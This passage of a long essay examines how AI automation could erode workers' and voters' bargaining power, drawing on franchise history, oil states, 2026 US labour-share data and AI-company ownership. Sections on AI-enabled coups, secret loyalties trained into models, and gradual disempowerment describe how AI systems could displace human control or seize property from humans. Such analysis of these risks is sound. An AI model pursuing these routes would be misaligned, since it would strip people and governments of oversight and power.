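Leicht assumes that American voters could tax, restrain or shut down AI companies. That is true only if voters keep their power after the economy stops needing their work. Governments and rich people have always needed many other people to run farms and factories, pay taxes and fight wars. Those people could refuse to cooperate until they got something in return, and some writers on AI fear that democracy depends on their ability to refuse.

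### Why elites gave poor people the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rulers of nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote to prevent revolution, even though a poor majority with the vote could tax the rich. They could have handed out money instead, but the poor had little reason to expect the payments to continue once the danger had passed.

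Suppose 90 poor people earn $10,000 each and ten rich people earn $210,000 each. The highest tax the rich can't escape is 50%, and sharing the revenue equally raises each poor person's income to $20,000. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave each poor person with about $16,700. The poor therefore prefer the tax to a revolution, but would rather revolt than get no redistribution.

If revolution is possible in only one year out of three, and the rich pay only in those years, poor people average about $13,300, so they do better to revolt when they can. The rich can prevent this by giving them the vote, because a poor majority will keep the tax even in years when revolution is impossible. If revolution is possible in more than two years out of three, the rich can keep power by paying, because poor people know the rich will have to pay in most years. Acemoglu and Robinson use this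 to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, got a welfare state decades before it became a democracy.

There is good evidence from Britain that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 reform, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. In Sweden, the upper classes accepted full democracy in 1918, after protests that they took for the start of a revolution.

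Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Enlightenment ideas explain these reforms, because the ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden acted on them. But they do attribute women's gaining the vote in Britain to changing values, and that reform did not threaten anyone's wealth. So people who could not start a revolution have still gained rights, at least when the powerful had little to lose by granting them.

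AI could make a revolt less likely to succeed while giving poor people more reason to attempt one. In the example, if robot guards limited rebels to a quarter of the economy, each poor person would get about $8,300. That is less than they already earn, so the rich would have no reason to give up anything. But if automation had also cut poor people's earnings to zero, they would have no earnings to lose by rebelling.

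Workers have often been necessary but powerless. Early nineteenth-century factories employed huge numbers of unskilled people, who earned low wages and mostly could not vote. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) argues that workers' power depended on the kind of worker owners needed. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Average pay in the American car industry rose from $594 a year in 1904 to over $1,600 in 1924. Owners had less to fear from voters who were financially comfortable.

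Boix adds that democracy is easier in rich countries because they can afford to compensate the losers from economic change. By his account, AI would help democracy by making countries richer and harm it by making them more unequal. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) also predicts that democracy will be fragile in very unequal countries, because redistribution costs the rich more there and gives them a stronger motive for a coup. France introduced universal male suffrage after the 1848 revolution, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

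Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality, so keeping the vote would not guarantee people a share of AI's profits.

### Carvalho's self-sufficient rich

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how AI could let the rich stop depending on everyone else. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a blacksmith and a clerk, and owed them protection in return. Modern elites supported public schools and hospitals partly because they needed skilled, healthy workers. Owners of capable robots would need none of these people, and Carvalho expects them to lose interest in paying for anyone else's education, health care or basic income.

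Owners might also become hard to tax. In Carvalho's example, a family owns a car factory, sells the cars, and pays cooks and gardeners out of the profits. The government taxes the profits, the wages and the purchases. If the family converts the factory to make household robots that grow its food and clean its house, the government has no sales or wages to tax.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model includes a similar way to escape taxes. The 50% limit on taxes in the example applies if people can produce half as much at home, untaxed, as in the market. If robots let the rich produce 95% as much at home, the limit falls to 5%. But a government could tax land and robots directly, and few families could make their own computer chips and medicines, so most would still have to trade.

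### The comparison with oil

Oil-rich countries offer some evidence about governments that don't depend on their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI would give every government the incentives of an oil state. A government funded by taxes on wages gains from building schools and roads, because better-educated workers with better transport earn more and pay more tax, while one funded by oil needs little more than wells, pipelines and ports. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by a few AI companies to neglect schools and welfare in the same way.

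In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that countries now compete partly by having educated people who are free to start businesses and move around. Such people tend to demand democracy and a share of the wealth. Cheap AI workers would remove much of this pressure.

Rich people would also have less need for talented people. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX had better engineers and left it far behind. If anyone with enough chips could run copies of the best engineer, a rich latecomer could buy the engineering talent that Bezos couldn't.

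But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

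Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats pay for welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and it implies that rulers would have less reason to provide welfare if AI makes revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who buys off the population can always return to repression. But Oman's sultan had decades to do so, and public services kept improving.

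Norway is the usual example of an oil country that treats its people well. *Resolving the automation paradox* contrasts it with other mineral-rich economies, where workers typically receive a small share of national income, wealth is very unequal and democratic records are poor. Norway puts its oil profits into a state-owned investment fund, which by 2025 held more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But it already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for Americans and Europeans, but only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

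Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, but we can learn little from revenue shares without knowing who controls the government. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway is one of the richest countries in the world and Congo is one of the five poorest.

The economic part of the oil curse is also doubtful in well-run countries. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, Frankel (2026) finds that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing.

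Norway is weaker evidence about full automation than it seems. It still collects most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs teachers, engineers and soldiers. Even Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, needs people in its police and army. No oil state has been able to do without its people entirely, so we don't know how even a good government would behave if it could. Rulers of oil states also have a reason to educate people for other work, because oil eventually runs out, whereas AI keeps improving.

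### How a small group could hold on to power

AI companies could influence governments long before anyone attempted a coup. Carvalho expects them to spend heavily on lobbying, political donations and the media. If people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare. Governments would then have to negotiate with the AI companies for money, and the companies would gain a say in how governments spent it.

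He also worries that these companies could punish a firm or a country by cutting off its AI, which would be like a strike by most of its workforce. This threat is weaker while good models are available to download. But an AI company could still win tax breaks and use the savings to lobby for more.

Voters can reverse a lobbyist's victory at the next election, but they might not get that chance after a coup. Seizing a country by force has always required many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. If AI could do some of their work, fewer people would be in a position to stop the plot. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If AI did the work of 95 of them, the chance would rise to 77%. These figures are only illustrative, because real officers influence one another.

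In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could enable coups. They worry about military AI that obeys one leader whatever the law requires, and about secret loyalties that someone could build into a model during training. A small group with exclusive access to the strongest models could also use them to plan a takeover or break into other people's systems. The plotters could be elected leaders, generals or people who run an AI company.

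The same technology could make coups harder. Human soldiers may obey an illegal order out of fear, but robots could be trained to refuse it. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their models this way, outsiders to check for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. But the people best placed to plan a coup may also be the ones deciding whether to adopt these protections.

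Alexander suggests that governments could require AI systems to obey them rather than the companies that built them. He also thinks power might be spread across so many companies and institutions that no group could overthrow the government. Requiring AI systems to obey the government would protect a country against an ambitious CEO, but it would help a president who refused to leave office. It would be safer if the systems also had to obey courts and legislatures.

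Rulers might not need robots to prevent a revolt. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition technology after unrest, that the technology helps prevent further unrest, and that China exports it to many autocracies and weak democracies. These systems still rely on human police to make arrests, so the findings show that AI can help a government control its people, but not that a government could control them without human officers.

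### Whether governments would keep paying

Rich countries already support millions of people whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to the old, the disabled and the very poor, and they see no reason why such payments couldn't continue indefinitely. If one rich person evades taxes, the other rich people's taxes fund the courts that force that person to pay, so each has a reason to keep contributing as long as the rest do.

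State support for pensioners and disabled people is good evidence that governments don't help only those who are useful to them. It is weaker evidence that people would be supported in a country where nobody's work is useful. Today's workers expect to grow old, and many have parents living on pensions. Under full automation, the money would come from owners who never expected to need a state payment. Support for people who have been severely disabled since birth is better evidence of generosity, but they are a small part of the population, and supporting them costs much less than supporting everyone would.

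Trammell and Ho agree that people might want something more secure. By the same logic, they write, robot owners could agree among themselves to give money to everyone else each year, without any law. Nobody proposes to rely on this, because a single dispute among the owners could end the payments. Trammell and Ho mention giving citizens shares, or even switches that could turn off some of the machines, to replace workers' current power to strike.

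Boix's point about rich countries applies here, since a very rich country could compensate everyone without taking much from its owners. American workers, for example, now earn 60% of the country's income, and if output grew tenfold, a 6% tax could replace all of those earnings. But the payments might then depend on the owners' goodwill, as poor people's incomes did before they could vote.

Redistribution might also do less harm once people no longer had to work. High taxes today can discourage people from taking a job or working longer hours. Mowshowitz discusses Trammell and Patel's argument that robots will work just as hard whatever the tax rate. He objects that whoever directs the robots could still change what they do in response to a tax, and that heavy redistribution could slow growth. Even if a tax didn't change how hard each robot worked, owners might build fewer robots or use them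 where the tax was lower.

A government that seizes a factory today may lose the managers and engineers who made it productive, which is one reason countries that respect property do better. AI would keep working for the new owner, so taking wealth from its owners would do little economic damage. This would make it easier for democracies to share wealth, but also for dictators to confiscate it.

Voters could use the power they still have before their labour loses its value. Alexander thinks government intervention is "pretty likely", partly because voters who tolerate billionaires today might feel differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats" ruling them forever. Mowshowitz also expects massive redistribution if democratic control lasts and inequality becomes extreme.

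Voters might act too late, however. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for decades before they collapse, so voters might see no emergency until they had lost most of their bargaining power. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. But an early law helps only if later governments keep it. The elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also could not make their promises credible until they gave up power.

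### Why the owners might lose too

Most of these arguments assume that the people who own AI will control the future. Fernando Borretti disagrees in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. He argues that the rich would be no more necessary than the workers they had replaced. Machines would run the companies, and the state would enforce the law. Shareholders would own "pieces of paper" whose value depended entirely on the state.

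Borretti imagines a war in which the government needs the shareholders' factories. The shareholders sue, so the government arrests them and takes their shares. The next day, the AI managers go back to building missiles, now for the government. The shareholders have no army, and the unemployed public doesn't want to rescue them.

Human officials would lose power next. A general who needs sleep would lose to an AI that can command around the clock, so countries at war would hand over more and more decisions to machines. Borretti expects the remaining human leaders to have only ceremonial roles.

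Borretti admits that his argument depends on the rich having little political power. Carvalho expects the opposite, and owners of the companies that supply a government's AI would have more influence than an ordinary millionaire. The last step of Borretti's argument also requires intense conflict between countries. Governments that agreed to keep humans in charge of their weapons, and could check that others did too, would have less reason to give up control. But his argument shows why shares alone might not protect their owners. Shareholders who had lost all other influence would depend on the government much as welfare recipients would.

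The decline of European landowners is a less violent precedent. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within two centuries they had lost most of their power, often without a revolution. The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares humanity as a whole to these landowners. If people lived off their ownership of an economy run by AI, AI systems could overtake them as the industrialists overtook the landowners.

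The landowners could have invested in factories and railways, but much of the new wealth came from firms that started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Landlords also knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on it would earn, so they couldn't set rents as high as the industrialists could afford. Human investors might understand AI-run companies even less, and managers often have more control over a company than its scattered shareholders.

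Even a small yearly loss in humans' share of the world's capital adds up. If humans started with all of it and lost 1% of their share to AI systems each year, they would own about half after 69 years. If they lost 10% a year, they would own less than half after seven. They could still get richer as their share shrank. If total wealth grew by 20% a year, human wealth would grow by 8% a year even with the 10% loss.

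An important weakness of the precedent is that industrialists could legally own factories, whereas AI systems may not be able to own property. If they can't, the wealth that old investors miss will go to other people, such as founders. Some landowners also did very well, including the Duke of Westminster's family, which owned fields that became part of central London and is still among the richest in Britain.

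*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes letting AI systems hold property through "A-corps", a kind of company for AI agents. In response to the objection that A-corps would gradually take over the economy, it argues that without them the profits of automation may go to the few companies that own the technology, and that governments could redistribute some of the money to people who lost their jobs. That is a fair reply about inequality, but A-corps would become harder to tax if they grew more powerful than governments. The paper relies on political remedies to keep people from losing power, so it doesn't solve that problem.

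*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control without a war, a coup or a rebellion by AI. Institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. As AI replaces workers, officials and artists, both kinds of influence weaken. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, so even cautious owners would feel pressure to hand over control to AI.

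Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and most economic activity eventually serves purposes they neither chose nor understand. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment could happen while every ordinary measure of prosperity improved, so people might not resist until it was too late.

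Both outcomes require AI systems to control spending as well as production. If people still held all the money, companies would have to make what people wanted, however few workers they employed. Kulveit and colleagues expect this protection to erode, because AI would increasingly make investment and purchasing decisions and some systems might effectively own themselves. They also warn that each kind of influence can undermine the others, since companies can spend their profits persuading voters and politicians to remove the rules that protect people. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

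### Whether property rights would survive

Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to last through such changes. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human law to control a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Even if AI systems obey the law, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with nearly all the capital if they are allowed to own property, because they will be better investors. Barring them from owning anything would make it hard for them to trade and run businesses.

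Hanson hoped that uploads would respect human property because they would rely on the same laws. Mowshowitz points out that AI systems could agree to respect one another's property while taking property from humans. Governments have often treated rich but powerless minorities this way. Hanson's hope is more plausible if humans and AI systems own shares in the same companies and use the same courts, since it would then be harder to rob one group without frightening the other.

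Extreme inequality could also weaken property rights while humans are still in charge. A reader replying to Mowshowitz argued that people with no stake in the existing order eventually stop supporting the laws that protect the rich. The rich might therefore have a selfish reason to share their wealth, but this reason would weaken if robots could protect them from everyone else.

These objections don't refute Trammell and Patel's claim about inequality, which applies only as long as people's property rights are upheld. If people lost all their property, shareholders would be no richer than anyone else.

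Borretti is therefore right that shares can't guarantee anyone a place in the future, but that is a poor reason not to own any. Shares would be valuable if property rights survived, and if those rights disappeared, people who had never bought shares would be no better off.

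## What the United States in 2026 shows so far

American companies build most of the world's frontier AI models, so if AI shifts income from workers to owners, the shift should appear early in American data. Workers' share of income is at a record low, but most of the fall came before AI could have caused it.

### A record-low labour share

Workers received 52.7% of what American businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share had stayed between 60 and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to *Fed's Barr* (2026), a Reuters report on a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. By the end of 2025 it had fallen to 53.8%, in figures the Bureau published in March 2026. So at least six points of the fall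 came before 2026, and about one point during it.

In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the record largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, to capital spending, and to firms hiring less after taking on too many people in the pandemic. The timing supports him, since the share had been falling for about two decades when ChatGPT came out. But AI could still have contributed to the latest figure, and Daco doesn't think the share will stop falling at 50%.

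The labour share appears to have changed for different reasons in different quarters of 2026. In the second quarter, businesses' prices rose at a yearly rate of 7.4%, while their labour cost per unit of output rose at only 1.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That difference is enough to lower the labour share by about 0.8 points in three months. Automation would be more likely to lower labour costs than to raise prices. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an analysis by Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley, who found that corporate profits outside finance rose by $400.9 billion that quarter because firms raised prices while their costs barely changed. Oil was driving up inflation at the time, so some of the extra profit may have gone to oil producers.

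The third quarter looks more like automation. Output grew at a yearly rate of 4.9% with no increase in hours worked, and labour cost per unit fell at a rate of 2.0%. But quarterly productivity figures are unreliable. In March 2026 the bureau put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. It has evidently lowered that figure since, because it now calls 4.9% the fastest growth since 2020. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, almost the same as the average since 1947.

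### What the labour share leaves out

Another official figure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, is lower still. It came to 49.6% of all American income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Self-employed people's earnings lower this share because they count toward total income but not toward employees' pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector.

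Housing also lowers the 49.6% figure. National accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and they count this rent as income although almost nobody works for it. Suppose a country's income is $100, including $50 paid to employees and $10 of this rent. If the rent doubles and nothing else changes, employees' share falls from 50% to about 45%, even though they earn as much as before and no machine has replaced anyone. The 52.7% figure leaves out owner-occupied housing, so growth in this rent can't explain its fall.

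The labour share depends partly on mark-ups, the amounts by which firms' prices exceed their costs. A bakery that pays $60 in wages for every $100 of value it adds has a labour share of 60%. If it charges more for the same bread, so that its value added rises to $110 while wages stay at $60, the share falls to about 55%, even though the bakery needs its bakers as much as before. The cause of the fall matters because more competition could bring the bakery's prices back down but would do little for bakers whom a machine had replaced.

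Neither figure subtracts the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If AI chips become obsolete as fast as Albrecht expects, the share of income that doesn't go to workers will rise partly because owners have to spend more on replacing them, which doesn't make the owners richer.

### Data centres and the investment they displace

AI could hurt workers even if it can't do their jobs. The economist Paul Krugman argued in October 2026 that investment in AI crowds out other investment that employs more people. If technology companies borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, interest rates can rise enough that housebuilders cancel projects. Suppose a billion dollars spent on housebuilding pays $400 million in American wages, while a billion spent on data centres pays only $150 million because much of it buys foreign-made servers. Shifting a billion dollars from houses to data centres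 would then cost American workers $250 million in wages.

Some of the evidence fits a division into winners and the rest. America's net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. Buying an imported server adds nothing to American output, because statisticians subtract the import from the investment. Roytburg describes high interest rates hurting the housing market while data-centre building booms.

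But inflation and government borrowing also keep interest rates up, so AI may explain only part of the weakness in housing. Data centres also employ builders, and a Chicago manager told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres. If Krugman is right, the harm should fade when the data-centre building boom ends, unlike the harm from machines that permanently replace people.

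### Slower raises in the most exposed jobs

The clearest sign of AI in American pay comes from a study of 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI using records of what people use Claude for, and matched this with official wage data. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed. After 2023, real wages in those 11 grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly than in occupations with low exposure, and employment didn't change significantly.

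The comparison measures how the pay gap between the two groups changed. For example, if pay in both groups had been growing at the same rate before 2023, and pay in the less exposed jobs then rose by 5%, pay in the exposed jobs would have fallen by 1.7%. Comparing the groups removes the effect of anything that hit both equally, such as general inflation, but not of a shock that hit mainly the exposed jobs. At about the same time, for instance, firms that had hired too many office workers in the pandemic were cutting back. The exposed group also has only 11 occupations, so trouble in one or two industries could account for much of the result.

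Low-paid workers did worst:

| Workers, by wage | Slowdown in real wage growth |
|---|---|
| Lowest-paid quarter | 10.7 points |
| Second quarter | 5.4 points |
| Third quarter | 4.0 points |
| Highest-paid quarter | No significant effect |

Apollo estimates that 5.8 million workers are losing about $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. It found no effect on blue-collar work.

Actual use is a better guide to workers' exposure to AI than estimates of what AI could do. In a survey of nearly 14,000 workers by Alexander Bick and colleagues, standard exposure scores, which rely on such estimates, explained only about half of the differences in AI use between occupations. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. Claude's usage records also measure actual use, but they over-represent programmers.

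Researchers at IESE Business School found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset of 138 million workers. At firms more exposed to AI, starting pay fell most for junior jobs, fell less for mid-level jobs, and held steady or rose for senior jobs. These firms also hired fewer juniors relative to mid-level staff. The similar results from two different methods make it more likely that AI is weakening the position of people at the start of their careers. But firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect whom they hire.

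These results are hard to reconcile with the many studies in which AI helps beginners most. One is the customer-support study that Leigh described. Another, described in Barr's *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), had professionals write short reports and analyses. AI cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%, and those who had done worst without it improved the most. Cruces and colleagues (2026) suggest this pattern arises because AI eases mental limits that hold back less educated people more than others.

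But those studies measure how well people work, not what employers pay them. If AI lets a beginner write as well as someone with five years' experience, more people can do the job, and an employer has less reason to offer any of them a raise. So the gap in performance could narrow while the gap in pay widens. Less educated people also use AI less. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used it in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school education or less.

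AI could still narrow pay gaps by competing with well-paid workers. According to Morgan Stanley, workers in highly exposed occupations earn a median of $97,000, more than twice the median in the least exposed ones. Bloom and colleagues showed in 2024 that AI would reduce the extra pay skilled workers earn if it could replace them more easily than less skilled workers can replace them. Apollo's finding that the best-paid quarter lost nothing suggests that this had not happened by 2025.

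Few people seem to have lost their jobs to AI. In July 2026 Barr saw "little evidence of economy-wide job displacement", though he cited research by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory suggesting that young people were finding it harder to get into some occupations. In November, according to IANS's *US* (2026), he again described displacement as relatively small and pointed to evidence that AI was raising demand in some sectors and creating new occupations. Unemployment was at an 18-month low of 4.1% in the summer, but this is weaker evidence of a healthy job market than usual, because millions of people had left the labour force. They left mostly because the population is ageing and because rising share prices let some older workers retire.

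Rising share prices also protect high earners, whose jobs look most exposed. The top fifth of earners own shares worth six times their yearly pay, while the bottom two-fifths own slightly less than one year's pay in shares. Morgan Stanley calculates that a 4% rise in a high earner's portfolio makes up for a 1% fall in pay. The top fifth's shares are worth $49.8 trillion, so a 4% gain is about $2 trillion, enough to replace 1% of their pay for 24 years. The bottom two-fifths would need their shares to rise by about 25% to get the same protection.

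### Four scenarios for the next thirty years

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) set out four scenarios for how AI could change American incomes over the next three decades. They start from official projections and add faster growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

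| Scenario | Size of the economy after 30 years | Workers displaced | Who gets the extra income | Top fifth's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains in proportion | 16% larger | None | Everyone | 52% |
| Inequality rises | 16% larger | None | The top fifth | 59% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 16% larger | 2% | The top fifth | 59% |
| Capital wins | 35% larger | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | 64% |

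The last column is a rough calculation that starts from the top fifth's 52% share of household income in 2024, according to Barr, and adds each scenario's extra income. In the fourth scenario, the average household in the top fifth would receive 7.3 times as much as the average household in the rest of the population, up from 4.3 times in 2024. If workers started with 60% of all income, they would end with about 44%. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches a similar labour share by 2030.

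Most people in the fourth scenario, the worst of the four, don't become poorer, but they fall behind in relative terms. Those who keep their jobs earn what they would have earned without the extra AI, and the government provides somewhat more services. But about ten million people lose their place in the workforce, and their incomes presumably fall.

The 2% in the third scenario could understate the harm, because different people would lose their jobs over time. Dynan and colleagues estimate that about three million people would be affected at any moment, and many millions over a few decades. A decade after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, many of the former operators were in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working. Towns that lost factories to Chinese competition in the 2000s generally recovered their employment, but almost entirely because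 new people took the new jobs. National employment could therefore look healthy even if the people who had lost their jobs never recovered.

The evidence so far fits the second scenario better than the others, because pay has weakened at the bottom and profits have risen without mass layoffs. But the fit is still poor, since much of the rise in profits came from higher prices. The scenarios with moderate gains add only half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which is too little to detect in figures that change by several points from one quarter to the next. Dynan and colleagues also leave out two milder possibilities, that AI might have little effect on growth or that it might raise pay most for people outside the top fifth.

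### What today's figures can tell us about full automation

Most people still work even in the fourth scenario, so it is far from the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe. A fall in the labour share from 60 to 53% in an economy that still needs its workers is not the start of a decline to zero. Mark-ups could have caused much of the fall, and they would not make workers replaceable.

Steady employment isn't much reassurance either, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise for decades before they collapse. The slower raises Apollo found in 11 occupations suggest that AI can weaken some workers' bargaining power, but they are limited evidence about full automation. Those workers can still move to jobs that AI can't do, and under full automation there would be no such jobs.

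A better warning sign might be the labour share of income in the industries that make machines. In American computers and electronics, workers' share has held steady at about half. If it began to fall quickly while prices stayed competitive, that would be much stronger evidence that machines were starting to reproduce themselves.

Figures on ownership would stay relevant for longer, because people would enter an economy without wages with whatever they already owned.

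### Who owns and controls the AI companies

Small American savers have had little chance to buy shares directly in the leading AI startups. Anthropic took a step towards changing this when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Under its filing, ordinary investors would share in the company's profits but have almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026).

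The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders would hold the power in the company. The trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share, held by a separate company they jointly own. Their control ends if that separate company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

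Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce the founders' wealth but not their vote in the company. The pledges also wouldn't necessarily give shares to people who have none. If the money went to foundations that spent slowly, it could keep growing for decades under the control of a few trustees.

One argument for this arrangement is that outside shareholders might push the company to release a dangerous model sooner, and trustees without stock have less to gain from doing so. But people who worry about a small group controlling very powerful AI have to trust both the founders and the trustees, and buying shares wouldn't give them a meaningful vote.

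How much it matters who owns an AI company depends on competition. Barr worries that AI may give large firms an unusually strong advantage, because the leaders have the most data and computing power and can use their own models to develop better ones. But in November he thought competition between AI companies had so far kept access to the technology relatively broad. If that competition lasts, customers will get much of the benefit through lower prices, and owning the companies will be less valuable.

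### Fewer cheap phones

Some people who don't use AI are already paying for the AI boom. Data centres need huge amounts of the memory chips that phones and computers also use. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

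IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026. It also forecasts that the number of phones priced under $200 will fall by two-thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. For example, if memory accounts for $25 of a $150 phone and $80 of a $1,000 phone, and makers pass on a doubling of its price, the cheap phone would cost 17% more and the expensive one 8% more.

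Some of the missing phones would still be on sale, but for more than $200. A $180 phone that became 29% more expensive would cost $232 and drop out of the under-$200 category even if just as many people bought it. But IDC also expects total phone shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 and again in 2027, so some people will keep an old phone or go without. Many of them will live in poor countries, where an extra $50 is a much larger part of a month's income.

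This is a small example of AI outbidding people for something they need, which is what Barnett fears. A memory shortage is easier to fix than a land shortage, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories. Until those factories open, data-centre owners can pay more for the same chips than someone looking for a $150 phone.

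## Taxes, transfers and public stakes in AI companies

Governments could share the gains from AI by taxing owners, paying everyone an income or giving everyone an ownership stake. In their September 2026 survey of such policies, Growiec and colleagues argue that some would stop working when people needed them most, because they apply to a kind of income that automation will shrink.

The survey divides the inputs to production into hardware and thinking. Hardware includes robots and compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on). Thinking can come from people or from AI software. Hardware and thinking each produce little without the other, so whichever is scarcer earns more.

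While AI is only a tool, human thinking is the scarce input. Better software makes an architect faster, but an architect still has to use it, so architects keep a large share of the income. Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone and people move to the others. AI companies may earn a lot for a while, but Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to fall towards its old level as the remaining human work becomes scarce and well paid.

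Under full automation, production no longer needs human thinking, and companies can copy software onto every existing machine, so machines become the scarce input. A warehouse with 1,000 robots gains from adding another robot, but not from adding another copy of the program that runs them. Nearly all income therefore goes to the owners of robots and compute, and only policies that spread the ownership of these machines, or the income from them, permanently reduce inequality.

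A tax on AI software, such as a charge for each token generated, could reduce inequality a lot at first because so few people own AI companies. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, the tax becomes irrelevant as software's share of income shrinks. But their model leaves out market power. A company with the only program good enough to run a warehouse's robots could charge the robots' owner most of the income they generate, so a software tax might remain effective for longer than Growiec and colleagues expect.

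### Basic income and basic capital

A universal basic income pays everyone cash regularly. Whether it reduces inequality depends mostly on who pays for it. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 in wages, and an owner earns $50,000 in wages and $400,000 from capital. A 20% tax on capital income raises $80,000, enough to pay each person $40,000. The worker then has $90,000 and the owner $410,000, so the owner's income falls from nine times the worker's to less than five times. If the government raised the same $80,000 from a flat tax on wages, each would pay $40,000 and get $40,000 back, leaving their incomes unchanged.

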